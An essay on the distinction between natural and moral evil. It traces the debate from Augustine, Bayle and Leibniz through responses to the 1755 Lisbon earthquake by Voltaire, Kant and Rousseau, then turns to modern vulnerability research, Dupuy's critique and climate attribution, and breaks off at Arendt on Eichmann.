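# Natural evil, moral evil and catastrophes without authors, from Lisbon to Hiroshima

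## What natural and moral evil are, and how Lisbon tested the distinction

Natural evil is suffering for which no human agent is responsible, such as the deaths in an earthquake. Moral evil is wrongdoing for which agents are responsible, such as murder. For centuries theologians used such distinctions to explain why a good God allows suffering and sin. The argument spread well beyond theology after 1 November 1755, when an earthquake, a tsunami and a fire destroyed Lisbon. It returned in a different form after the Second World War. Human beings had carried out the murders at Auschwitz and the bombing of Hiroshima, but wicked intentions seemed to some philosophers too small a cause for harm of that size. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy holds that such events, and later the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, have blurred the distinction between natural and moral evil.

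In "natural evil" and "moral evil", the word "evil" has an old, broad sense. According to *The Concept of Evil* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers any bad state of affairs, wrongful act or character flaw, even a toothache or a white lie. The narrow sense, now more common in politics and law, covers only the morally worst acts and people, and the usual examples are atrocities such as the Holocaust and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only moral agents and their actions can be evil in the narrow sense, so an earthquake cannot be, and "natural evil" sounds odd to most people who are not doing theology.

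The encyclopedia defines natural evils as bad states of affairs that do not result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, and moral evils as those that do. Because the definition includes negligence, if a landlord lets a staircase rot and a tenant falls through it, the injury is a moral evil even though the landlord wished nobody harm. But if a careful driver kills a child who runs out from behind a van, the death is a natural evil, like a death in a hurricane, because it results from neither intention nor negligence. The distinction therefore depends on whether somebody has to answer for the harm, not on whether people or nature caused it. The hard cases are large harms that people plainly caused but nobody meant.

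The distinction determines whether there is anyone to accuse. Victims can demand punishment or an apology for a moral evil, but they can only mourn and rebuild after a natural one. People have devised ingenious ways to treat apparently natural evils as moral ones, and *Kinds and Origins of Evil*, another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, collects the main approaches. In the Book of Job, Eliphaz blames Job for his own suffering, telling him that the innocent do not perish. Others have blamed Adam, whose sin spoiled nature for everyone after him, or non-human spirits, or God himself for creating a world in which sentient creatures suffer so terribly. A modern version blames us for emitting greenhouse gases that make our descendants suffer three generations later.

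### Theodicy from Augustine to Leibniz

A theodicy is a justification of God in the face of evil. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz coined the word in the 1690s from the Greek for God and justice, but the best-known theodicy is some thirteen centuries older and comes from Augustine, the North African bishop and theologian. In his dialogue *On the Free Choice of the Will*, Evodius asks whether God is the author of evil. Augustine answers that people use the word "evil" both for what someone does and for what someone suffers. God does no evil because he is good, but he is also just and so punishes evildoers, and punishment is an evil to the person who undergoes it. Because providence governs the world, nobody is punished unjustly. God is therefore the author of the evil people suffer, but not of the evil they do. Each evildoer is the author of his own evil, because God could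 not justly punish a deed unless it came from the doer's will.

Augustine tells Evodius that "evil could not occur without an author," and his scheme leaves no place for suffering that simply happens. On these terms, an earthquake that buries a city is a punishment, and the reasoning holds only as long as one can believe that everyone under the rubble deserved it. Augustine himself had struggled to hold on to this idea. In the *Confessions* he recalls trying repeatedly, without lasting success, to see that we do evil because of free will and suffer it because of God's just judgement.

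The dialogue also places the evil of an act inside the agent. Augustine argues that a man who would sleep with another's wife if he got the chance is no less guilty than one who does. Evodius suggests, and Augustine agrees, that someone who throws a weapon by chance, imprudently and against his will, may kill without sinning. The modern definition includes negligence, so under it that careless man may well have done a moral evil.

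Augustine saw that if souls come from God and sins come from souls, the sins might be traced back to God. Christians took from him the answer that God made human beings free, that a free being can choose evil, and that God permits the choice without willing it.

Pierre Bayle (1647–1706), a French Protestant who wrote in exile in Rotterdam, attacked the claim that God only "permits" moral evil. *Pierre Bayle* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relates that the French authorities could not reach him, so they imprisoned his brother over one of his books, and the brother died in his cell. In an objection that Leibniz later copied out in order to answer it, Bayle imagines giving a man a silk cord, knowing for certain that he will strangle himself with it. Bayle argues that this would kill the man as surely as stabbing him, and that it even seems more malicious because it leaves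 him all the trouble and all the blame. He puts a creator who gives creatures free will, knowing for certain that they will ruin themselves with it, in the same position. In effect, Bayle was denying that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it can excuse a giver who foresees the harm with certainty and could have withheld the gift.

Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697) carries the attack further in its articles on the Manichaeans, an ancient sect who believed in two first principles, one good and one evil. In the reconstruction given in Hickson's *Theodicy and Toleration in Bayle's Dictionary* (2013), the believer in one God wins easily if the disputants argue only from the idea of a perfect being, but the Manichaean wins if they argue from experience, from a world that shows "everywhere prisons and hospitals, gallows and beggars". Bayle has his Manichaean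 add that a good system must above all account for experience. Bayle concluded that the Manichaean objections are unanswerable "at the tribunal of reason" and that Christians should turn to scripture instead. Some scholars take this for disguised atheism. Hickson instead reads it as an argument for toleration. Christian churches had been accusing one another of making God the author of sin ever since Luther and Calvin, and if no church can clear itself of the charge, none has much ground for persecuting another over it.

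Leibniz discussed the *Dictionary* with Sophie Charlotte and others at the Prussian court, and developed these conversations into the *Theodicy*, published anonymously in 1710. Feeney (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, separates two charges Leibniz had to answer: that God is the author of sin, and that God should have done better, whether or not he is its author.

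Leibniz answered the charge that God should have done better by reasoning from God's nature rather than from observation of the world. In the parts of the *Theodicy* titled *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, he defines a world as the whole of everything that ever exists, and argues that God has infinitely many possible worlds to choose from. A perfectly wise being never acts without a reason. If there were no best world, only an endless series of better ones, God would have had no reason to choose any of them and would have created nothing. Since a world does exist, there must be a best one, and God in his goodness chose it, so ours is the best. God could have chosen another world without contradiction, but his choice was morally necessary, in the sense that we can count on a wise person not to do something very foolish.

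Leibniz admits that one can imagine worlds without sin or unhappiness, but he denies that they would be better. He argues that everything in a world is connected, as in an ocean where the least movement spreads to any distance, so removing even the smallest evil would make it a different world. He answers Bayle's example of the silk cord in the same way. The giver of the cord has to consider only one man, whereas God has to consider the whole universe, where the ruin of those who misuse their freedom is connected to a greater good elsewhere. For Leibniz, God may will suffering as a penalty or as a means to some good. God never wills sin, but permits it because the best plan includes it.

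This answers Bayle less fully than it seems to. Bayle had argued that believers in one God lose the debate once it turns to experience, and Leibniz mostly avoids arguing from experience. He concedes that he cannot show in detail why the sinless worlds are inferior, and he asks the reader to infer it from the fact that God chose this one. He conjectures, for instance, that happy creatures may inhabit other suns, but his argument does not depend on such conjectures. No calamity, however large, could refute a doctrine that rests on this inference, and for the same reason the doctrine offers little comfort to survivors.

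The Lisbon earthquake cannot have given Europeans the idea that suffering is one thing and sin another, because Leibniz had distinguished them in print forty-five years earlier. His *Theodicy* divides evil into metaphysical evil, which is mere imperfection, physical evil, which is suffering, and moral evil, which is sin. Imperfection comes first because every created thing falls short of God. *Leibniz's Metaphysical Evil Revisited* (Antognazza, 2014) quotes his line that there is "an original imperfection in the creature before sin". This imperfection leaves creatures open to both pain and wrongdoing.

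Leibniz sorts evils by what they are, whereas the terms "natural" and "moral", as defined above, sort them by where they come from. For Leibniz, a murder is a moral evil and the victim's pain a physical one, but classified by origin, both are moral evils. Like Augustine, Leibniz still holds that someone wills physical evil for a reason.

### The disaster of 1 November 1755

The earthquake struck at about 9.40 in the morning on All Saints' Day. Its centre lay under the Atlantic, some 290 kilometres south-west of Lisbon, and modern estimates of its magnitude run from 7.7 to 9.0. The shaking lasted between three and a half and six minutes and opened fissures five metres wide in the middle of the city. Survivors ran to the open docks, where they watched the sea draw back and expose mud and lost cargo. About forty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami came over the harbour and up the river Tagus,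 and two more waves followed. Meanwhile, candles lit for the feast in homes and churches had fallen over and started a firestorm, which asphyxiated people thirty metres from the flames. Hundreds of patients burned to death in the Royal Hospital of All Saints.

The disaster destroyed about 85 per cent of Lisbon's buildings. An estimated 30,000 to 40,000 of the city's roughly 200,000 inhabitants died, and estimates for Portugal, Spain and Morocco together range from 40,000 to 50,000. The usual figure of 10,000 for Morocco is the least certain, because reports from there are hard to distinguish from those of another earthquake on 18 and 19 November.

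Lisbon was a devout Catholic city, and the disaster destroyed almost every important church there on a major feast day. Many theologians called it a judgement from God, as Augustine's reasoning would suggest. But a judgement ought to fall on the guilty, and this one had struck churches on a morning when the faithful had most reason to be in them. The king and his court escaped unharmed because one of his daughters had wanted to spend the holiday out of town, and they had left after Mass at sunrise. The disaster did not contradict the claim that every victim deserved to die, or that the best possible world required their deaths, but it made both claims very hard to defend to a survivor.

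The chief minister, the future Marquis of Pombal, sent every parish in the country a questionnaire that treated the earthquake as a physical process. Priests had to report how long the shaking lasted, whether buildings fell more to one side than the other, and whether the sea rose or fell first. Bayle had already argued in 1682 that comets are natural events and not signs of God's anger, but the earthquake also left tens of thousands of deaths to explain. Voltaire, Kant and Rousseau all wrote about Lisbon within a year, and they disagreed about what remains to be explained if the earthquake was not a punishment from God.

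Two and a half centuries later, Dupuy took up the argument again. He is a philosopher at the École Polytechnique and Stanford University who describes himself as Christian by culture, though not necessarily by religion. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 prompted his short book *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* (Dupuy, 2005), whose chapters move from Lisbon to Sumatra and then to Auschwitz and Hiroshima. An English edition followed in 2015, with a postscript on Fukushima, where a tsunami had caused a nuclear disaster in March 2011. Less than four months after that disaster, he lectured on the same theme in Tokyo. The lecture, *Un paradis habité par des meurtriers sans méchanceté* ("a paradise inhabited by murderers without malice") (Dupuy, 2011), states his main claim, that evil has become separated from the intentions of those who commit it.

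To test that claim, we have to separate whether human beings caused a harm from whether anyone intended or expected it, because the words "natural" and "moral" combine the two questions. A harm is intended if someone aims at it, foreseen if people expect it without aiming at it, and unforeseen if nobody expects it. Hiroshima was an intended harm, and Dupuy himself classifies it that way. Climate change is a foreseen harm, since those who burn coal and oil want the energy and not the warming.

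Other placements are open to dispute. Forecasters saw Hurricane Katrina coming, but, as Dupuy recalls, a *New York Times* headline called it "a man-made disaster" because nobody had maintained New Orleans's flood defences. The table therefore classifies only the storm, and some of the deaths may belong in the row above. The operators at Chernobyl did not expect their reactor to explode. If they or its designers ought to have expected it, the accident is a moral evil through negligence. If nobody was at fault, the definition makes it a natural evil, even though it happened at a power station. A prophet had announced in 1752 that an earthquake would destroy Lisbon on All Saints' Day, but this was a lucky guess rather than foresight. One cell is empty unless one believes, as Augustine did, that God inflicts suffering as a punishment.

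| Cause of the harm | Intended | Foreseen but not aimed at | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Climate change from greenhouse gases | Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 |
| Not human | (empty, unless God punishes) | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Lisbon earthquake, 1755 |

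## Blind nature or human fault: Voltaire, Kant, Rousseau and their heirs

Voltaire was living near Geneva when the news from Lisbon reached him. In a letter of 24 November 1755, *On the Earthquake of Lisbon, to M. Tronchin of Lyons*, he called the disaster "a cruel piece of natural philosophy" and wondered what the preachers would say, especially if the palace of the Inquisition was still standing. He hoped that the inquisitors had died like everyone else. He thought this should teach people not to persecute one another, because while a few hypocrites burn a few fanatics, the earth opens and swallows both.

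Voltaire began his *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster* within weeks of the earthquake, and it appeared in 1756. He first attacks the idea that God was punishing the city. He points to infants lying dead on their mothers' breasts and asks what crime they had committed. He then asks whether Lisbon had been more vicious than London, Paris or Madrid, where people were still dancing. The comparison is a fair test, because if disasters punish sin, the most sinful places should suffer most, and nobody has shown that they do. A believer can reply that everyone, infants included, inherits guilt from Adam, but Parisians inherit it too, so it cannot explain why the earthquake destroyed Lisbon rather than Paris.

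Voltaire also attacks the optimism of Leibniz and of the English poet Alexander Pope, who had written that whatever is, is right. He asks whether the universe would have been worse without "this hellish gulf in Portugal", and why an all-powerful God could not at least have put the earthquake in a desert. Leibniz had claimed that everything in a world is connected. Voltaire answers that God holds the chain of causes and is not bound by it.

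He then imagines giving the survivors the optimists' message that their homes had fallen for the good of the world, that other people would build palaces in their place, and that the North was growing rich on their loss. The cruelty of this message doesn't by itself prove the doctrine false. But Pope and Leibniz had offered their doctrine partly as a comfort, and Voltaire thought it could comfort only people far from the disaster. He similarly objects to an old comparison between human beings and a potter's clay, because people, unlike an urn that slips from the potter's hand and breaks, feel pain and ask for an explanation.

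Optimists also held that one creature's loss is another's gain, and Voltaire traces these gains from one predator to the next. A vulture tears its prey apart and finds that all is well, until an eagle kills it. A man shoots the eagle and then dies on a battlefield, where birds eat him. Voltaire sees no way the ills of each could add up to the good of all.

Voltaire has no explanation of his own. He considers that God may be punishing inherited guilt or pursuing cold designs without pity or anger, that matter may be faulty and resist God, and that this life may be a trial before a better one. None of these satisfies him, and he rejects outright the Manichaean answer of a second, evil power. He prefers Bayle, who taught him to doubt. "Nature is dumb, in vain appeal to it," he writes, and in the next line he demands a word from God. So Voltaire believes that nature has an author, but he denies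 that we can infer the author's intentions from the destruction, whether angry or secretly kind. The poem ends with submission to Providence and the hope that all will be well one day, though it calls the belief that all is well now an idle dream.

### Kant's essays of 1756

Voltaire's poem leaves the survivors with little to do except mourn and hope. Immanuel Kant, then a little-known lecturer of thirty-one in the Prussian city of Königsberg, had more practical advice. Between January and April 1756 he published three essays that look for the physical causes of earthquakes.

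Amador's *The Causes of 1755 Lisbon Earthquake on Kant* reconstructs Kant's theory of earthquakes. Kant thought the young Earth was a fluid mass that cooled from the outside. Air and water rose from the centre and collected under the hardening crust, leaving a network of caverns that still links distant regions. The caverns contain a mixture of iron and sulphur, which heats up and catches fire when water reaches it. Hot gases then rush along the passages and shake the ground above. Kant relied on experiments by the French academician Nicolas Lémery, who imitated a volcano by burying iron filings and powdered sulphur and wetting them.

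Kant also asked why the water had risen by several feet at Glückstadt and Husum, in northern Germany. He thought an ordinary wave could not have done this after travelling several hundred miles, so he supposed that the sea floor had jolted too suddenly for the water to move aside, and that the water had transmitted the blow as a solid body would. Other writers had blamed the planets or the Moon. In his third essay Kant replied that their pull was far too weak, and that the Moon had been in its last phase on 1 November, when Newton's theory predicts less attraction.

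Geologists have abandoned the burning caverns that Kant blamed for earthquakes, but like him they still expect a cause to be large enough for its effect. Poggi and Caramel (2016), in *Se non esistesse un luogo dove stare al sicuro*, quote his mockery of people who blamed the planets, fetching the origin of an evil from thousands of miles away when they could find it close by. Sin explains earthquakes no better than the planets did. Kant writes that the motives for piety that preachers take from earthquakes are "without doubt the weakest" of all. He tells his Prussian readers to take comfort from living on a plain, since earthquakes are more common in mountains.

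Kant still thought that God stood behind the laws of nature. He argues that earthquakes follow from those laws just as familiar nuisances do, and that the nuisances seem more natural only because we are used to them. At the end of the second essay, *History and natural description of the most noteworthy occurrences of the earthquake*, he sketches his own theodicy. People, he says, are a part of nature and want to be the whole. In his view, they wrongly take themselves, rather than nature as a whole, to be the object of God's actions, and they cannot know God's intentions in any particular case.

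Such modesty can become indifference to human suffering. In a 1755 book on the origin of the heavens, Kant had written that earthquakes and floods wipe entire peoples off the earth without nature seeming to suffer any loss. He advised his readers to get used to such upheavals and even to watch them with a kind of pleasure. Leibniz would have recognised this way of thinking, which Voltaire was attacking.

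The first essay is kinder, because in it Kant asks what the survivors should do. He believed that earthquakes run in the same direction as mountain ranges and great rivers, so he thought Lisbon had made its disaster worse by stretching along the Tagus, and that the survivors should not rebuild along the same line. Amador finds no proof that the city's planners followed him, although part of the new Lisbon runs at right angles to the river. Kant was wrong about the direction of earthquakes, but seven months before Rousseau made the point famous, he had seen that where and how people build affects how many of them die in an event without moral meaning.

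### Did modern thinking begin at Lisbon?

In *Evil in Modern Thought* (2002), the American philosopher Susan Neiman argues that modern thinking begins by separating natural evil from moral evil. Before the Lisbon earthquake, on her account, Europeans assumed that the two were connected, usually as crime and punishment. Afterwards they came to see a natural disaster as something to predict and control, with no meaning to interpret, and they kept the word "evil" for what people do. Neiman regards this as a kind of growing up, in which people stopped blaming God for the state of the world and began to take responsibility for it.

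Neiman's thesis is about the link between natural and moral evil, so we have to ask whether that link held until 1755 and broke then. She does not claim that the two were first distinguished in 1755. Augustine and Leibniz had both drawn a similar distinction earlier, and Strickland (2017), in *How Leibniz would have responded to the Lisbon earthquake*, quotes her remark that the earthquake "focused the problem" of faith in providence "but it didn't invent it".

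Leibniz died in 1716, but Strickland works out what he would have said about the Lisbon earthquake. According to the usual account, which Strickland finds in Neiman and others, Leibniz would have appealed to the laws of nature. God chose simple and general laws because such laws are part of what makes a world the best. These laws sometimes produce earthquakes, which God does not want for their own sake, but he will not break his laws to prevent them. Many readers find this heartless. The philosopher Martin Lin objects that we would think a person morally defective if they were willing to accept suffering in exchange for order and simplicity.

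Strickland argues that the usual account explains only the shaking of the ground, and that the suffering needs its own justification. For Leibniz, all suffering either punishes a sin or prepares the sufferer for greater happiness, as a seed suffers in the earth before it bears fruit. In a neglected text, Leibniz adds that God has fitted things together by "some infallible calculation". Strickland takes this to mean that God arranged the world from the start so that misfortunes often strike people when they deserve them, without any miracle. In his example, a branch falls on someone shortly after he has sinned. It falls from natural causes, but the pain is still a punishment. On this view, the Lisbon earthquake as a whole was not a punishment, but some of the suffering in it may have been, and no human being could tell which.

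So forty-five years before Lisbon, Leibniz still connected suffering with sin, as Neiman's thesis requires. But he kept the connection out of his science. When he wrote about the landslide of 1618 at Plurs, which killed at least a thousand people, or the flood that devastated Lombardy in 1705, he discussed the physical events but not the suffering. Educated people could already study disasters this way and still believe that God had a purpose in them.

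The belief also survived 1755. Kant ended his earthquake essay with a theodicy, and Voltaire refused to rebel against Providence. Eurozine's *Theology of tidal waves*, an essay on Lisbon and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, grants that ideas of divine punishment persisted among ordinary people but argues that the educated could no longer defend them. Strickland thinks Leibniz himself would have had no reason to change his mind. Lisbon made many people unwilling to talk as he had, without refuting him. Neiman's thesis is believable if it is about that change in what people were willing to say, though the change was slower than a single date suggests.

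### Rousseau's reply to Voltaire

Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered the poem on 18 August 1756. He is now a hero to people who blame disasters on human beings, but he wrote to defend God. In *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, he complains that Voltaire has taken away his consolation. Pope and Leibniz tell him to be patient because God chose the plan with the least evil and the most good, while Voltaire tells him to suffer without hope. Voltaire had assumed that optimism could not comfort anyone in pain, but Rousseau, who describes himself as poor, obscure and incurably ill, says that it comforts him. He finds that all is well, while Voltaire, who is rich and famous and has an excellent doctor for a friend, finds only evil on earth.

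Rousseau defends God by blaming man. He can see no other source of moral evil, and he thinks most of our physical misfortunes are our own work as well. He argues that nature did not bring together twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys at Lisbon. If the inhabitants had lived further apart and in lighter buildings, the losses would have been much smaller, perhaps nil. Everyone would have fled at the first shock and been twenty leagues away the next day, as cheerful as if nothing had happened. But many stayed, or died trying to fetch their clothes, papers or money. Rousseau says that a man's own person has become the least part of himself, and hardly seems worth saving when he has lost everything else.

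Voltaire wished that the earthquake had struck a desert. According to The News' *Lisbon and philosophical tremors*, Rousseau replied that earthquakes do happen in deserts but cause no havoc because nobody has built anything there.

Rousseau makes two accusations, against different people. The first is against the generations who crowded so many people into tall stone buildings on dangerous ground, which no single victim chose. The second is against the victims who went back for their belongings. The facts of the day support the first much better than the second. Lighter buildings would certainly have saved lives, though they would not have stopped the tsunami. Many people did leave their houses and ran to the open docks, where the tsunami drowned them, and the patients who burned in the royal hospital could not run.

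Rousseau's followers have dropped another part of the letter without comment. In it, he suggests that some of those who died under the ruins escaped something worse, since a quick death may be better than a long illness among useless doctors, impatient heirs and priests. This resembles the consolation that Voltaire had imagined reading out to the survivors.

Six years later, in *Emile*, Rousseau put the doctrine in its most sweeping form. A country priest tells his listener to stop looking for the author of evil: "you are that author." There is no evil except the evil you do and the evil you suffer, he says, and both come from you. Rousseau keeps Augustine's division but attributes the evil we suffer to us instead of God. Kant, who admired *Emile*, wrote in a private note that after Newton and Rousseau "God is justified". According to Poggi and Caramel, who quote the note, Kant credited Rousseau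 with finding a hidden law in human affairs, as Newton had found one in the heavens.

The doctrine that we cause most of our own suffering was meant to clear God of blame, but it is also useful to people who do not believe in him, because it implies that we can do something about that suffering.

### Vulnerability and the phrase "natural disaster"

Social scientists took up Rousseau's argument in earnest in the 1970s. In April 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner, who studied disasters at the University of Bradford, published a two-page article in *Nature*, *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*. They pointed out that large disasters had become more frequent over the previous fifty years and that the heaviest losses fell on poor countries. Geology and climate had not changed enough to explain this. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, mainly because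 of their social and economic conditions, and that planners should treat this vulnerability as the real cause of disaster.

The argument has a weak point, because a rising count of disasters may partly reflect better reporting and a larger population. But its main idea does not depend on the trend. A disaster happens where an extreme physical event meets people who cannot withstand it, and if either is missing there is no disaster. Wisner later put this into a formula with Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon and Ian Davis, in their textbook *At Risk* (1994):

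Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability

The hazard is the physical event, such as an earthquake or a storm of a given strength. Vulnerability covers whatever affects people's ability to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from the event, such as their housing, their income and whether anyone warns them. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, the risk is zero if either is zero. An earthquake in an empty desert poses no risk because nobody is there to be harmed, as Rousseau told Voltaire. Differences in vulnerability also mean that earthquakes of the same strength can kill a handful of people in one city and tens of thousands in another.

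Many people who work on disasters have concluded that the phrase "natural disaster" is a mistake. Dupuy, in *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles* (2005), quotes a French association for sustainable development. According to the association, the United Nations' decade for reducing natural disasters, which ended around 2000, concluded among other things that nobody should speak of natural disasters any more. People cannot prevent a natural hazard, but "social vulnerability" turns it into a catastrophe. A campaign called No Natural Disasters now asks journalists and aid agencies to drop the adjective. The campaigners worry that officials use it as an excuse, since calling a flood natural implies that nobody could have done much about it.

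The tsunami of 26 December 2004 seemed to many people to prove the campaigners right. According to an essay in Eurozine, it killed close to 300,000 people, about 230,000 of them in the Indonesian province of Aceh. The essay argues that a disaster with such consequences could hardly have struck the rich countries of the North Atlantic or the North Pacific, because they had the knowledge and technology to reduce the harm. This made an apparently random event evidence of injustice. Six years later a tsunami killed more than 15,000 people on the Pacific coast of Japan, a rich country with sea walls and a warning system. The number was far smaller than in 2004, as the theory of vulnerability would predict, but it was still very large. A strong enough hazard can overwhelm even a rich and well-prepared society.

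### Hurricane Katrina and Dupuy's objection

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded New Orleans. That October, Dupuy published an essay asking in its title whether natural disasters still exist. He accepts much of what critics of the American government were saying. They said the storm had revealed a society weakened by lasting inequality and underfunded public services, whose elite had abandoned the poor. Opponents of the war in Iraq argued that National Guard troops from the southern states could have saved lives at home if the government had not sent them abroad.

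The comparison with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 puzzled Dupuy. Societies usually unite against an enemy from outside. Americans had rallied round their president after the attacks, but the hurricane split them between those who still supported the government and those who held it entirely responsible, as though the storm were a human misdeed. They had therefore treated the attacks, which human beings had planned, as something from outside, and the hurricane as something from within. Dupuy adds that the attackers had claimed no responsibility at the time, announced no aims and seemed not to care who their victims were, so that the attacks resembled the blind violence of an earthquake.

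Dupuy blames Rousseau for the confusion. After Lisbon, he argues, Europeans could no longer be satisfied with Leibniz, and Rousseau replaced him by putting humanity on trial instead of God. Theodicy became what Dupuy calls anthropodicy, in which human beings have to justify themselves in their own eyes because nobody else is left to answer for the evil in the world. He thinks this task is impossible and unreasonable, because it leaves nothing outside human responsibility, not even chance. Every evil becomes a problem with a solution, and if the evil persists, someone must have failed to solve it.

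Dupuy thinks this reasoning will lead Rousseau's successors to count death among the evils that we make for ourselves, which Rousseau did not do. He cites a parable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits). About a hundred thousand people die of age-related causes every day. Bostrom finds it inconsistent that we accept these deaths, when the world would demand action if a tsunami killed as many people daily. The inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise regards disease and death, at any age, as calamities and problems to be solved. Dupuy replies that people have always coped with being mortal by giving death a meaning, for instance by thinking of a life as a story with a beginning and an end, and that they cannot give meaning to something they are only trying to get rid of.

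He also sees a political danger. A free society has to set its own limits, and Rousseau wanted its laws to bind citizens as firmly as the laws of nature do, even though the citizens know they made those laws themselves. If people come to think they can redesign nature itself, they lose their model of a limit they cannot change.

The complaint about meaning has some merit, because people in despair may need care that even an accurate report on flood defences cannot give. After the 2004 tsunami, Nils Elvander, a retired Swedish political scientist, announced in a newspaper that he was returning to the Church although he was still an atheist. According to Eurozine, he did not want an explanation of the waves. He thought that people in despair would need care for their souls, and he did not expect secular institutions to provide it.

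The slope is less convincing, because Dupuy does not distinguish between being able to prevent a harm and being to blame for it. Bostrom thinks that medicine should fight ageing, but in his parable he does not blame anyone for causing it. Conversely, we can blame a builder for a school that collapses without regarding old age as a scandal. Accepting Rousseau's point about the houses of Lisbon therefore does not commit anyone to trying to live for ever.

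Rousseau's sentence from *Emile* can even support the opposite conclusion. *From Theodicy to Anthropodicy*, a 2025 article in the journal *Religions*, cites it to support the view that evil requires an intention to harm, or at least moral indifference to the consequences of one's actions. On that view, storms and earthquakes are not evils, because they have no intentions. This anthropodicy covers only what people do to one another, unlike the one Dupuy fears, in which humans take responsibility for everything.

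Vulnerability researchers would probably reply more simply that nature is the first of the two terms in their formula, so they have not denied that some things lie outside human control. The text that Dupuy quotes against them even states that the hazard exists and that nobody can prevent it. They could add that they study why more poor people die than rich people, which is a question about housing and money and does not require them to accuse humanity.

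This is a good answer to the charge that they leave nothing to nature, but they have sometimes invited the charge. The 1976 article called vulnerability the real cause, and the slogan "no natural disasters" leaves out the hazard. The formula supports neither claim, because it multiplies hazard by vulnerability, and the disaster disappears if either is zero. We therefore cannot use it to divide the deaths between people and nature, just as we cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

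It also doesn't establish who is at fault. With hindsight, almost any death in a disaster looks preventable under some other arrangement of the world, including one in which nobody built Lisbon. The political theorist Judith Shklar offers a better test in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990). She thinks it is too simple to call a disaster a misfortune if nature caused it and an injustice if some ill-intentioned person did, as we usually do. An earthquake is a natural event, but it is also an injustice if buildings fell because contractors ignored the building code, or if officials failed to prepare. Where the line falls depends on what people can prevent at the time and on who draws it. She asks us to listen to the victims first, since those who could have helped have an interest in calling the event bad luck.

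Shklar takes the idea of passive injustice from the Roman statesman Cicero. Citizens and officials commit it when they see an injustice and look away, though they have the means and a civic duty to act. It does not cover every failure to relieve suffering. On this test the hurricane of 2005 was a misfortune, but the neglect of New Orleans's flood defences was an injustice if the officials in charge knew of the danger and could have repaired them, even though none of them wanted anyone to drown. Shklar also recognises the opposite temptation, which worries Dupuy, to look for a culprit because blame is easier to bear than chance. She deals with it by asking, in each case, what particular people could have done.

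### Tracing heatwaves to named producers

The researchers' reply to Dupuy assumes that people cannot prevent the hazard. This is still true of earthquakes, but now only partly true of some kinds of weather. Dupuy predicted in 2005 that future droughts, cyclones and tsunamis would be products of our own actions. He was wrong to include tsunamis, most of which come from undersea earthquakes, but scientists can now quantify his claim about the weather.

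*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, published in *Nature* in September 2025 by Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, estimates how much 180 "carbon majors" contributed to heatwaves. These are large producers of oil, gas, coal and cement, both companies and states. The researchers took 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database. They used temperature records and climate models to estimate how likely each heatwave was in the climate of its own time and in that of 1850–1900. They then estimated how much each producer's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, had warmed the planet, and used this to work out how much the producer had added to each heatwave.

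Climate change made all 213 heatwaves more likely and more intense. It made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Emissions from the 180 producers accounted for half of the increase in intensity since 1850–1900. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the earlier climate.

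In the terms of the formula, people now cause part of the hazard. When a heatwave kills old people in badly insulated flats, landlords and city councils may be partly responsible, and so may oil companies on another continent. Rousseau said that nature had not built the houses of Lisbon, but he never suggested that the inhabitants had helped to cause the earthquake.

But the researchers measured causes, which does not establish fault. They assigned the emissions to the producers, but the same carbon dioxide could be assigned to the drivers and power stations that burned the fuel, or to the governments that subsidised it. Some of the emissions also date from a time when hardly anyone expected them to warm the planet. To call a producer's share of a heatwave a moral evil, one must also show that the producer knew, or ought to have known, what its fuel would do, and that it could have acted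 differently. Dupuy likewise predicted that we would set off the droughts and storms of the future mostly without wanting to or knowing it, and Rousseau's sentence about the author of evil does not account for people who cause harm in this way.

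## Arendt and Anders on great crimes without great malice

Dupuy took the idea that people can do enormous harm without much malice from two German Jewish philosophers who had fled Hitler. Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) and Günther Anders (1902–1992) had both studied under Martin Heidegger and were married to each other from 1929 to 1937. According to Marcuse (2000), in *Günther Anders*, Anders later said that she had found his pessimism "hard to bear". Arendt wrote about a man who had sent Jews to their deaths, and Anders mostly about the atomic bomb. *Reflexión después de Auschwitz e Hiroshima* compares the two and finds that they shared many themes, but that Anders concentrated on technology and Arendt on totalitarian politics and people's ability to act.

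Dupuy's *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (2021), the English version of his Fukushima lecture, presents Arendt and Anders as closer allies than they were. In his account, Arendt diagnosed a lack of imagination in one man, and Anders showed that all of us suffer from it once our power to act becomes too great for us.

### Arendt on Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the extermination camps. As Garcia (2024) recounts in *Nós, os filhos de Eichmann*, he took part in the Wannsee Conference of 1942, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. After the war he escaped to Argentina and lived there as Ricardo Klement until Israeli agents seized him in 1960. Arendt reported on his trial in Jerusalem for *The New Yorker* and published the reports in 1963 as *Eichmann in Jerusalem: A Report on the Banality of Evil*.

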